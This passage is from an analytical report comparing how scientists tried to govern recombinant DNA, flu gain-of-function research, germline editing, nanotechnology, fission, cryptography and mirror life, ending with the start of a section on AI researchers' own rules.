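Scientists therefore never had a period in which they could set the rules for molecular nanotechnology. Nobody could build the machines, there was no way to make builders comply, and no outside body accepted the rules. Scientists had not yet gained any control when the 2003 law was passed, so the law did not mark the end of it. Materials scientists had no comparable period of control over their own products either. Companies and regulators wrote the main voluntary schemes, and governments later made some of the duties compulsory.

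### The guidelines and the technology today

The 2006 version of the guidelines was still labeled "draft". Foresight has also taken part in slower work on formal standards. According to *Foresight's Standards for Molecular Nanosystems*, the Foresight Institute has belonged since July 2005 to the American group that advises the International Organization for Standardization on nanotechnology. The international committee has working groups on terminology, measurement, safety and the specification of materials. Such standards can help a regulator decide what a company is selling, but they do not restrict self-replicating machines.

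There is no public evidence that anyone has built a general-purpose assembler or a factory of the kind Drexler described. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that examined the risks, was highly uncertain whether self-replicating machines able to consume the Earth's resources were possible, and noted that someone would have to design them deliberately. It was more concerned that precise manufacturing, if it ever worked, would let people produce new weapons quickly and cheaply with very little equipment.

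Some supporters of the guidelines have proposed trying again when the technology is closer. *Recombinant DNA and Self-replicating Molecular Manufacturing* (Lewis, 2009) argued for considering a conference like Asilomar once self-replicating nanotechnology was imminent, because scientists would then know more about the machines and could identify the people making them. That moment would be hard to recognize before companies or governments had a strong interest in going ahead. In 2003, Drexler had told Smalley that failing to develop molecular manufacturing in a competitive world would amount to "unilateral disarmament".

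## Did commercialization, diffusion or state interest end scientists' control?

No single cause ended scientists' control in all four cases. A government agency replaced the flu researchers' pause. The spread of skill let He Jiankui get around the agreement on edited babies. Commercial ambition was at most one of several influences on the San Francisco laboratory that broke the recombinant DNA rules. Nobody ever controlled molecular nanotechnology. Across the cases, scientists' rules failed when nobody who could withhold money, materials or a job from the people concerned was willing to do so to enforce them.

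### The main dates

The table counts intervals from calendar month to calendar month. A window ends when an outside body takes over the rules, someone evades them without penalty, or the community drops them.

| | Recombinant DNA | Gain-of-function | Germline editing | Molecular nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First public alarm | September 1973 | September 2011 | March 2015 | 1986 |
| First collective rule | July 1974 | January 2012 | March 2015 | June 2000 |
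| First known evasion | February 1977 | None known | April 2018 | None possible yet |
| First binding outside rule | February 1977 (Cambridge) | February 2013 | December 2015 in the US; earlier elsewhere | None |
| First company or large state program | April 1976 (Genentech) | Before 2011 (NIH flu network) | August 2025 (start-ups) | 2000 (US nanotechnology initiative) |
| End of window | February 1977 | January 2013 | April 2018 | Never opened |
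| Months from alarm to rule | 10 | 4 | 0 | About 168 |
| Months from rule to end of window | 31 | 12 | 37 | None |

Several of these dates are matters of judgment. The table dates the alarm over recombinant DNA from 21 September 1973, when *Science* printed the letter from the Gordon Conference. But Yi notes that Jim Shapiro and Jonathan Beckwith had already warned the public about the genetic manipulation of people when they isolated a single gene at Harvard in November 1969. Counting from then, biologists took 56 months to agree on a rule for recombinant DNA and more than 45 years to agree on one for germline editing. The table uses the later dates because the 1969 warning was not about a particular technique that scientists could write a rule for.

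The end dates are even more debatable. If Baltimore was right about a Soviet violation of the 1974 moratorium, someone had evaded the recombinant DNA rules within seven months. That window lasted 23 months if the NIH guidelines of June 1976 count as government rules, or 53 months if biologists stayed in charge until the health secretary changed the membership of RAC. The flu researchers' window shrinks to two months if the general policy of March 2012 closed it. The window for germline editing could have closed after nine months, when Congress barred the FDA from considering trials, or it could still be open, if He Jiankui's dismissal counts as a penalty from the scientific community. The ranges overlap, so small differences between the cases mean little.

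### The test of commercialization

In his 2008 essay in *Nature*, Berg argued that publicly funded scientists should work out rules with the public as early as possible, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated a field. According to Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics*, part of his reasoning was that most recombinant DNA researchers of the 1970s worked in public institutions and so could meet and speak freely, whereas economic self-interest now complicates many scientific issues.

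Berg had taken part in the change he described. By the end of 1980, he and three partners had founded a research company, DNAX, which the drug maker Schering-Plough bought in 1982, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Molecular Biology and a Changing Academic Landscape, 1980-present*.

Corporate scientists did not dominate any of these fields when scientists lost control. Very few registrants at the 1973 Gordon Conference came from private industry. Genentech was ten months old when the San Francisco laboratory broke the rules, and was paying for research in a university laboratory. No company is known to have had a part in the flu researchers' pause or its end, and companies openly planning to edit embryos appeared 88 months after He Jiankui started a pregnancy. Scientists can therefore lose control without corporate dominance. Berg may still be right that scientists cannot establish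 control once companies dominate, but these four cases do not test that claim.

Some of his colleagues had reached a similar view by 2000, when many of the original organizers attended an anniversary meeting. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) reports that participants thought the 1975 model no longer suited new technologies, partly because powerful commercial interests in genomics had created conflicts of interest that made self-governance less legitimate. They also blamed polarized opinion about biotechnology, and the disputes over genetically modified food had shown that scientists' assurances about containment did not settle public concerns about ethics and commerce.

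The best evidence against Berg's argument appears to be that companies followed the NIH guidelines although NIH could not compel them. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015) describes compliance outside NIH's grants as voluntary. But Peterson reports that Joseph Califano, the health secretary, instructed the Food and Drug Administration to announce that it would approve products made with recombinant DNA only if their developers had followed the guidelines. A drug company that ignored them risked being unable to sell its product. The companies' compliance shows that scientists' rules can influence companies when a regulator controls access to the market, but it is much weaker evidence that companies would obey such rules without that pressure.

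Corporate scientists were also part of the original process. The Asilomar organizers wanted some of them there because industrial production would involve much larger volumes. Aaron Shatkin, who led the working group on animal viruses, worked at an institute supported by the drug company Roche. DNAX later let its staff publish freely to attract good scientists. Researchers who publish still need editors and colleagues to think well of them, wherever they work. Other scientists have less influence over a corporate researcher whose work is secret and who doesn't need grants.

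Self-interest predated the biotechnology companies. Berg recalled that scientists at Asilomar recognized the risks of other people's experiments but not those of their own. The commercial possibilities were also apparent well before the moratorium. Yi describes a November 1969 PhD proposal in which Peter Lobban, a Stanford student, suggested using cells with recombined genes to make human hormones. Biologists still observed the moratorium in 1974, although some already knew that the technique might be valuable. By 1977 there were investors, and several laboratories were racing for the same gene. Commercial pressure probably contributed to that year's breach, but scientific rivalry could also have caused it.

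### The test of diffusion

The spread of skill does not seem to have ended scientists' control, because the dates in the table suggest that windows were longer for technologies that more people could use. The window was shortest for the flu researchers, the smallest group, and longest for germline editing, even though CRISPR was the most widely available of the three techniques.

In 1974 a handful of laboratories could do recombinant DNA work. About 130 of the 143 scientists registered for the Gordon Conference attended, and only some of them used the technique. A newcomer needed enzymes, a suitable plasmid and a safe laboratory. Peterson reports that preparing Berg's laboratory for his planned work cost tens of thousands of dollars, and that some of the precautions proposed at Asilomar would have cost him more. The scientists who called for the moratorium made their concerns public partly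 because they expected the technique to attract many new researchers.

No comparable counts of laboratories exist for 2012 or 2018, so the comparison depends on less direct evidence. By 2012 two teams had made bird flu that spread between ferrets, and 40 researchers eventually signed the statements on the pause. The work required live H5N1 virus, laboratory animals and a high-containment building, so few newcomers could attempt it. By 2018 researchers in many countries could use CRISPR, and fertility clinics employed people who could handle embryos. The virologist Michael Imperiale said in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that tools for altering genetic material had become easier to use, cheaper and widely accessible. He Jiankui's project still needed a hospital, volunteers and a well-funded team. Far more people could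 have attempted it than could have repeated the flu experiments, but very few of them wanted to.

The number of capable people seems to affect how scientists lose control more than when they lose it. A funding agency could take over the rules for flu research quickly because there were few researchers and many of them depended on it. No agency could do that for embryo editing, and scientists lost control when one individual ignored the agreement. Recombinant DNA was somewhere in between, and in February 1977 a laboratory breach and a city's takeover of the rules came within three days of each other. With only three cases, this pattern may be a coincidence.

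Skill can also spread within a community faster than its rules do. Norton Zinder, who helped draft the moratorium, said in 1975 that most early recombinant DNA researchers had trained in biochemistry or molecular biology, knew little microbiology and did not know the usual ways to avoid infecting themselves. Axel Ullrich's breach in San Francisco began with a rumor. Better training might have prevented that mistake, but not his decision to carry on once he knew the rule.

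### Three kinds of state interest

Governments restricted some of these technologies, promoted others and sometimes lent scientists their authority. Only restriction closed a window.

Biologists could enforce their rules once public agencies adopted them. British agencies had their own reason to act. In March 1973, a visiting technician caught smallpox at a London laboratory and passed it to others, and two people died. Peterson thinks the outbreak made the British public more receptive to the moratorium, which the Medical Research Council backed.

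In the United States, NIH adopted the scientists' rules, but its director, Donald Fredrickson, insisted on consulting the public, although some scientists strongly disliked the idea. He revived an advisory committee and gave it 20 members, only four of them scientists familiar with molecular biology. The others included two college students, a federal judge and President Johnson's former consumer adviser. By early 1976, before anyone is known to have broken the guidelines, biologists were sharing the process with outsiders chosen by a government official.

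Government restrictions ended the flu researchers' chance to set their own rules and helped to end it for recombinant DNA researchers, but this describes what happened much better than it explains it. The flu researchers had asked for time so that governments could consider the issue, and when the pause ended they had no rules of their own to propose. The Cambridge council did act before it knew of any breach, but it adopted most of what the scientists had written. The best examples of governments pursuing their own ends came years after scientists had lost control. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes one of them, the US decision in May 2025 to withhold federal support from certain foreign research.

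State promotion did not end scientists' control in any of these cases, but it can keep scientists from gaining control or limit their control to their own country. These effects are easy to miss when comparing end dates. The US nanotechnology initiative paid mostly for work that the Foresight guidelines did not cover, so it did little to help those guidelines gain influence. The Asilomar scientists never had influence over the Soviet weapons program FERMENT.

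### Disagreement among scientists

Biologists disagreed sharply about recombinant DNA and still wrote rules, which suggests that disagreement alone did not end scientists' control. In 1975, RAC adopted draft guidelines that many people thought were weaker than the Asilomar statement. Berg and other participants criticized the draft, and 48 biologists at a Cold Spring Harbor workshop signed a protest. A new subcommittee with more cautious members then wrote another draft, and RAC tightened the guidelines that December after several days of argument.

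NIH's advisory process gave the biologists a way to agree on a text, and they could compromise over how much precaution to require. Berg later wrote that the Asilomar debate turned when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and matching the safety rules to that risk. The flu researchers of 2014 disagreed about whether anyone should make potential pandemic viruses at all, which is much harder to settle by adjusting the level of precaution.

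A narrow agenda also helped the Asilomar conference in 1975. A commentary excerpted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) records a consensus that the conference succeeded only because its organizers kept to questions of safety. *CRISPR Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, however, treats that narrowing as a democratic failure. Berg doubted that the method would work for today's more contentious questions, and predicted that such a conference would be "doomed to acrimony and policy stagnation" (quoted in InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering*).

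Disagreement therefore helps explain why some communities fail to write a rule. It explains less well why scientists break rules, because almost every scientist He Jiankui consulted in the West seems to have advised him against the experiment.

### A hazard that proved small

Fear can make people follow a rule without outside pressure. Janet Mertz, whose planned experiment began the recombinant DNA debate, said she had not wanted to be the person who "created a monster that killed a million people", according to Distillations. As such fears faded, researchers had less reason to put up with delays. This was probably part of the reason younger scientists in San Francisco were ignoring the rules some months before specialists at Falmouth dismissed the risk of an epidemic.

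The strongest evidence that the hazard was small came after February 1977, so it better explains why the rules were relaxed than why scientists lost control of them. The law article *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) credits the Asilomar precautions with enabling decades of research without a documented public health incident, but if the experiments were harmless, the record would look the same without the precautions. A small hazard also explains only one of the four cases, recombinant DNA, because nobody has shown that a more transmissible flu virus or an edited embryo is safe.

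### Rules made too late or too early

The flu researchers agreed to pause only after two teams had made the viruses, and they kept control for the shortest time. The moratorium on recombinant DNA and the agreement on germline editing came before most of the experiments they covered, and in both cases scientists kept control for at least two and a half years. Agreeing to limits before doing the experiments seems to help, perhaps because scientists who have not yet done an experiment have less to defend.

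The nanotechnology guidelines show that a rule can also come too early. Grace counts a response as early if it begins at least fifteen years before the expected event. The machines covered by the Foresight guidelines still do not exist, 26 years after the guidelines appeared. Scientists seem to have had their best chance when a few laboratories could do the work but most had not started. That period was short for recombinant DNA. Researchers first put animal DNA into bacteria in 1973, and the moratorium followed about a year later.

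### Power on loan from funders

Scientists may also never have had much power of their own, only the use of power that belonged to funders. This explanation fits the four cases better than commercialization, diffusion or state promotion does. NIH used its control over grants to enforce rules that biologists had largely written, and later to impose its own rules on flu research. US federal agencies could not fund embryo editing, so they had no grants to withhold over it. Foresight never persuaded a major funder to adopt its guidelines.

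The 1974 moratorium is the main evidence against it. American biologists kept to the halt for seven months before NIH adopted any rules. The National Academy supported the halt, use of Cohen's plasmid came with conditions, and biologists strongly wanted to avoid legislation. This was enough for a short halt to two types of experiment, but it might not have been enough for the guidelines, which required expensive laboratories and lasted for years.

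The claim that scientists borrowed their power from government can also become a truism, since a government with legal authority could always have overruled them. It is more useful to ask who used the available penalties. NIH could have withheld grants from the San Francisco laboratory and did not, so even an agency willing to back scientists' rules may not enforce them against a successful research group.

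### Whether the causes follow an order

Skill, companies and governments did not enter in the same order in all four cases. Recombinant DNA comes closest to the order people might expect, in which skill spreads first, companies follow and governments step in last. Genentech was founded ten months before Cambridge passed its ordinance, but a British public agency had effectively banned some experiments in 1974, and the Soviet program had begun by early 1975. In flu research, the state was paying for the work before anyone warned about it, and companies played little part. Several countries had outlawed germline editing before CRISPR existed, and companies arrived last. The nanotechnology guidelines and the main American funding program both date from 2000.

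Commercialization, diffusion and state interest combine, mainly by weakening the same means of enforcement. A company can pay researchers who would otherwise need grants. Published methods and widely available supplies let people work without help from the scientists who made the rules, and a government that pays for research can use its grants to enforce its own rules. All three matter for germline editing today, because the skill is widespread, investors are backing companies, and the American ban on edited pregnancies must be renewed every year.

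### The limits of four cases

Four cases cannot show how often any of these causes ends scientists' control. Scientists had a window of control in only three of them, and there are at least seven possible explanations, counting the rival ones, so some patterns will appear by chance. Several causes were also often present together. In February 1977 there were investors, newcomers, a scientific race and a worried city council, and we cannot test what would have happened if one of them had been absent.

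These cases are also famous, and how an episode ends partly determines whether it becomes famous. Fewer historians would study an agreement that scientists quietly kept or forgot. Blue and Hogan mention that people have applied versions of the Asilomar model to synthetic biology, geoengineering and environmental algorithms, none of which this comparison covers.

Most of the evidence is American. NIH funded such a large share of biology that it had unusual influence over researchers, and scientists in a country with many funders or a secretive government might have had a very different experience. The four cases also influenced one another, so they are not independent trials. Berg and Baltimore helped write both the 1975 recombinant DNA statement and the 2015 article on germline editing, and the Foresight guidelines cited NIH's rules as a precedent.

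These limits weaken the finding about enforcement less than the others because its evidence comes from events within each case, not from comparing the lengths of the windows. NIH did not penalize the San Francisco laboratory, and it replaced the flu researchers' pause with its own rules. The colleagues who might have exposed He Jiankui kept quiet, and Foresight had nothing to withhold from anyone. The finding would hold if any one case were left out, whereas the argument against commercialization rests mostly on recombinant DNA, the one against diffusion mostly on germline editing, and the one against the state mostly on flu research. The longest window of 37 months is much less secure because a single newly discovered breach could shorten it.

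## Do nuclear fission, cryptography and mirror life fit the same explanation?

Nuclear fission and cryptography mostly fit the explanation that scientists' rules fail when nobody with power over the people they apply to will enforce them, but mirror life is not yet a test of it. In 1939 physicists asked a French laboratory to keep its fission results secret. The laboratory refused, and the physicists had nothing they could withhold from it as a penalty. Around 1980 American cryptographers agreed to show their papers to an intelligence agency before publication, but the scheme had no penalties and later faded. In December 2024 biologists warned against creating mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules, but nobody can make such organisms yet.

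| | Fission | Cryptography | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main call for restraint | February–April 1939 | From 1977 | December 2024 |
| Who made it | Refugee physicists | The National Security Agency | 38 scientists |
| Collective arrangement | Review of papers for American journals, from June 1940 | Voluntary review of papers, in use by 1982 | Signed appeal, 2025 |
| Main means of enforcement | Editors' refusal to print | None | Funders' refusal to pay |
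| Outcome | Secrecy held until the government took over | Researchers kept the freedom to publish | No known attempt to build a mirror organism |

### Fission, 1939–40

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, it releases energy and a few more neutrons. If those neutrons split enough other nuclei, they sustain a chain reaction, which can drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, thought of chain reactions in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's 1976 history, recounts that Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. He predicted that many people would think it "premature to take some action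 until it will be too late", 45 years before Collingridge published his dilemma.

News of fission reached Szilard in New York in January 1939. He suggested secrecy to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who thought a chain reaction unlikely and answered "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose laboratory in Paris was working on the same problem. In *The Intellectual Migration* he remembered telling Joliot that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. The letter itself was more tentative. In it, Szilard said he was writing to explain a cable he might send later if physicists in New York agreed on anything. No cable came for weeks, and in March the French group reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

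Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing at Columbia. They and their colleagues sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Within days Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, had persuaded a reluctant Fermi to ask the journal to delay printing. At the end of the month a friend of Joliot's collaborator Hans Halban cabled a full plan to Paris. Authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would hold them back. Meanwhile, laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

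Joliot refused. His team replied in early April that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported the Washington group's work. They had misunderstood, since that group had seen only a harmless side effect. The US government's official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, also gives a single publication as the apparent reason for his refusal. Weart found several other reasons. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and his team doubted that everyone would keep a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. The closest thing to a commercial motive in the dispute was the team's fear that they would struggle to raise money to develop nuclear power if rivals published first.

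The Columbia physicists then released their papers. On 22 April *Nature* printed a French estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments about it, and both governments began to support research.

Diffusion cannot explain this failure, because only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing the crucial experiment. Szilard's side had no control over Joliot's funding or position. It could have offered him access to American results, but Fermi saw no point in secrecy once the French had published their first paper.

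After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard urged a new federal committee on uranium to impose secrecy, but at its meeting on 27 April 1940 the only response came from an admiral attending as an observer, who suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard was already withholding his own paper on reactors. At about this time, Fermi's department asked Fermi, over his objections, to keep quiet about a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists later got that measurement wrong and spent the war trying to use a much scarcer material.

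In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, turned these separate decisions into a system. He had recently joined a division of the National Research Council, and wrote to journal editors proposing that a committee of physicists read every paper on fission before publication. The committee would circulate sensitive papers to a limited number of people and eventually publish them with their original dates, so that authors would not lose credit. The editors agreed, and within a few weeks American journals had stopped publishing sensitive work on fission. No official had taken part. The physicists controlled this secrecy for two years at most, because the US Army took over the bomb project in 1942.

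Breit had a means of enforcement that Szilard had lacked in Paris. Nearly all important American physics papers went through one editor's office, so an author who ignored the committee would have struggled to publish. But physicists seem to have complied mainly because France was collapsing and they feared Germany. Ernest Lawrence, who ran a large laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Fear of a shared enemy can therefore make scientists comply without penalties, at least for a while, and an explanation based only on grants, jobs and materials leaves this out.

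Fission is also a poor example of a state taking power from scientists, because the physicists lost control to governments whose help they had sought. According to the official history, a small group of mostly foreign-born physicists pressed for secrecy and government support, while their American-born colleagues were not used to thinking about military applications. A participant on the French side, quoted in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *World War II*, recalls that after open publication ended, "we influenced very much first the French government and then the British government".

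### Cryptography, 1976–82

In the 1970s academics began to make major discoveries in cryptography, the study of codes, which governments had largely kept to themselves. The most important was public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. According to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), officials feared that open publication would give other governments codes the NSA could not easily break, or alert them to weaknesses in their existing codes.

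In 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) to warn that some papers at a coming symposium might break the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, which treated military cryptography as a munition. The papers included work by the Stanford researcher Martin Hellman, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Meyer worked for the NSA but gave only his home address. The agency's director denied that it had tried to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own. The IEEE went ahead with the symposium, and the government took no action. Professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the presenters would have their universities' legal backing.

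The next year the Patent Office went further and ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, to keep secret an encryption device he had invented or face up to two years in prison. It sent a similar order to three engineers in Seattle who had designed a cheap voice scrambler. Both orders caused a public outcry, and the government withdrew them within months. The House Committee on Government Operations (1980) later studied invention secrecy and academic cryptography together.

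The NSA also tried to influence research grants. The National Science Foundation (NSF) agreed in 1977 to send the agency cryptography proposals for comment, but said it would disregard any objection made without reasons. In 1980 the NSA's director warned that publishing the likely results of two projects would seriously harm national security. The applicants were Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of RSA, a well-known public-key system. The NSA suggested that they discuss funding with it instead. The NSF funded both projects, but made Adleman promise to report any results that might need to be classified and to delay publishing them for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT, where Rivest worked, objected to this wording and negotiated a different version.

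In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, which proposed a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. They decided against requiring authors to submit papers to the NSA, partly because they had not been able to judge for themselves how much secrecy was necessary, and recommended a voluntary trial instead. Authors would send papers to the NSA and to a journal at the same time, and the agency would explain any changes it wanted as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser, but could still publish regardless of the committee's view. Davida, the only member to dissent, feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

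By 1982 the NSA had read about 46 papers and raised concerns about only two, which it resolved with the authors. The whole field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so a fair number of authors must have taken part. The NSA was still dissatisfied because it thought a "blockbuster" paper might reach the public before anyone could stop it. It expected this danger to grow as private companies drew more people into the field.

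The review never became compulsory, and a law article, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, soon judged that it had failed and called for legislation. It probably faded because authors had to do little for it and gained little from it. It suited a field of a few dozen researchers who mostly worked with one another, but newcomers from industry had less reason to consult an agency that could not punish them. Opinion was also turning against secrecy. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences report concluded that relying on secrecy would weaken American technology and so harm national security.

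In the cryptography dispute, the state wanted restraint and the scientists resisted, which reverses the usual roles. The NSA had a strong interest, technical skill and some legal tools, but it lost because the agency that controlled most of the relevant grants would not withhold them on its behalf. Scientists' own rules have failed for much the same reason. Commercial demand also helped the researchers, because businesses needed good encryption to protect against fraud and even the government had reason to want them to have it. Academic cryptographers kept their freedom to publish, although in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI chose to withhold the methods behind cryptographic findings of their own.

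### The warning about mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in either of two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. All known organisms build their DNA from right-handed components and their proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. It might grow much as an ordinary bacterium does but escape immune systems and many of the viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check, because these recognize microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. It could not evolve from existing life, so it will exist only if someone builds it.

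Chemists at Purdue University briefly pointed out the danger of mirror life in 1992, but few biologists took it seriously. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes a February 2019 workshop where some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists recommended mirror bacteria to the NSF as an exciting project. John Glass, who works on synthetic cells, recalled that everybody there "thought this was cool" and that nobody present was an immunologist or infectious disease specialist. That year the NSF awarded $3 million for work toward mirror cells, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*.

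Kevin Esvelt of MIT began studying the risks at about the same time, with money from Open Philanthropy. In February 2022 he described his worries to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman asked ecologists and immunologists, and none could reassure him. Glass and Kate Adamala, who had shared the NSF grant, eventually joined a group that spent months trying to prove the fear wrong.

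They failed, and 38 scientists published their conclusions in *Science* in December 2024, along with a 299-page technical report. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) wrote that they could not rule out lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Most had started out skeptical. They argued that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling new evidence of safety, that authorities should not permit research with that aim, and that funders should not support it. They also wanted limits on a few of the steps toward a mirror cell, but no new restrictions on making individual mirror molecules for medicine. They thought the ability to create mirror organisms was at least ten years away.

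The warning quickly attracted support. Two of its authors reported in Think Global Health that, after the anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined the group in signing an appeal against creating mirror life. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) reports that a German government advisory committee on biological safety independently examined the analysis and supported its main findings. The chair of the ethics committee at the Institut Pasteur, which hosted a conference in Paris that June, said that research to create mirror life "should not be pursued". Participants at a meeting in Manchester in September discussed where to set the limits.

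Organizations with money or authority then made commitments. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large charities that fund science said they would not finance work leading to a mirror microbe. UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and in July 2026 the US government barred federal money for creating mirror organisms. The nonprofit that the scientists founded to continue the discussion also took it to a meeting of American immunologists, the specialists missing in 2019, according to *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026).

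### The case that a ban is premature

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, is the most prominent critic of early limits. In *Nature*, Zhu (2025) agreed that scientists should not create dangerous organisms, but objected to restricting basic research over such a remote threat. His laboratory needed nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment, and nobody can yet assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts. He proposed treating the first such cell as a checkpoint. He argued that a mirror version would be much harder to build, so governments would still have time to write rules and would know more by then.

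His proposal assumes that scientists will still be able to agree on limits, and make others comply, when the checkpoint arrives. By then, more laboratories might have the relevant skills, and companies might depend on some of the techniques. Sebastian Oehm, a co-author of the 2024 warning, said in BBC Science Focus's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026) that "you don't want to draw the line just before the final bad outcome", because a small breach would then put the world at risk.

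Other critics doubt the danger itself. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, points out that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells. Andy Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin ranks mirror life at about "position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) reports that participants in an October 2025 workshop kept returning to how uncertain even the experts were. Experiments on mirror molecules can reduce that uncertainty, but only a living mirror bacterium would settle the question, and the warning was meant to keep anyone from making one.

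The practical dispute is over whether to make mirror ribosomes, mirror-image versions of the structures in cells that assemble proteins. Adamala thinks scientists should stop before making one, because she believes the remaining steps to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Zhu's group has been trying to make a simplified one since 2016. He expects it to speed up the search for drugs, and says the simplified version could produce only short proteins. Zhu could be right about the science even though he has more to lose from a limit than most of his critics do.

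Mirror bacteria have no market, but companies are already interested in mirror molecules, which last longer in the body than ordinary ones. Zhu counts dozens of them in development as drugs. Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a drug company, said "we should not restrict research too early", quoted in Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*. But Oehm, who wants early limits, co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins. The warning proposed no limits on such work, which made it easier for companies to accept. A ban on mirror ribosomes would probably meet more resistance.

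### Early timing and the absence of commerce

Szilard had both advantages in 1939 and failed. When he appealed to Joliot, within weeks of hearing about fission, two laboratories were doing the important experiment and nobody had nuclear power to sell. Breit succeeded sixteen months later. The basic facts were public by then, but the results on carbon and an early prediction of plutonium, the material in one of the first atomic bombs, were not. A technology usually depends on many discoveries, so a rule that comes too late to keep the first one secret can still keep later ones secret.

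The absence of commerce has a weaker record than early timing in helping scientists keep control. It did not help Szilard, and scientists lost control of flu research and embryo editing without much commercial pressure. In cryptography, commercial demand supported the outcome that most researchers wanted. Early timing did not help Szilard or the Foresight Institute either, but it did help the biologists of 1974. Early timing probably matters more because it makes restraint easier for people who are willing to accept it, though it gives nobody the power to stop someone who refuses, as Joliot did.

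The standing of the person asking for restraint may matter as much. Weart thinks the French would have found the secrecy plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. The mirror life warning had two Nobel laureates among its authors, along with several people who had wanted to build a mirror organism themselves.

### Whether mirror life is a success

It is too early to call mirror life a success, though the start is promising. Researchers gave up a goal that some of them had held for years and had public money to pursue. In February 2026, The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reported that the warning's authors did not believe anyone was still actively pursuing that goal. The Foresight Institute's nanotechnology guidelines also came early, but no major funder adopted them.

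Funders have unusual power over mirror life. Cuéllar and colleagues estimate that speeding up the creation of a mirror bacterium would take $500 million to $1 billion. Few organizations could spend that much without public money, so a refusal by the largest funders would stop most attempts, though not one by a determined state. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* therefore recommends working with China in particular. It calls secrecy "infeasible and destabilizing" because the materials and skills are available worldwide, which means that Breit's 1940 method of keeping research secret would not work here.

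The White House wrote the July 2026 ban on funding mirror-life research, but the scientists who had warned about mirror life 19 months earlier had asked funders to refuse such work. The ban therefore looks more like NIH's adoption of the Asilomar rules than its replacement of the flu researchers' pause, though it could count as the end of the scientists' control because the White House wrote it.

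So far nobody has had much reason to break the agreement. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), published by RAND in November, estimates that mirror life could arrive in 10 to 30 years, and most scientists see little benefit in it. The agreement will probably face its first test sooner, when a laboratory is close to making a working mirror ribosome and its funders have to decide whether to keep paying for the work.

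## Which rules have AI researchers made for themselves, and did they hold?

No rule that AI researchers have agreed on as a field has stopped a leading company from training or releasing a model. Between 2017 and 2025 they signed principles and wrote open letters, and one major conference required them to describe the effects of their work. Only the conference could penalize anyone. The rules that stopped work in 2026 were company policies, and each applied only to the company that wrote it. In September 2026 the heads of four rival companies said publicly that development should slow down, but by late November they had not agreed on a common limit.

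| Date | Who acted | Request or rule | Means of enforcement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Participants in a conference at Asilomar | 23 broad principles | None | Thousands signed, but nobody could check compliance |
| February 2019 | OpenAI | Delay the full release of GPT-2 | Possession of the model | Full release after nine months |
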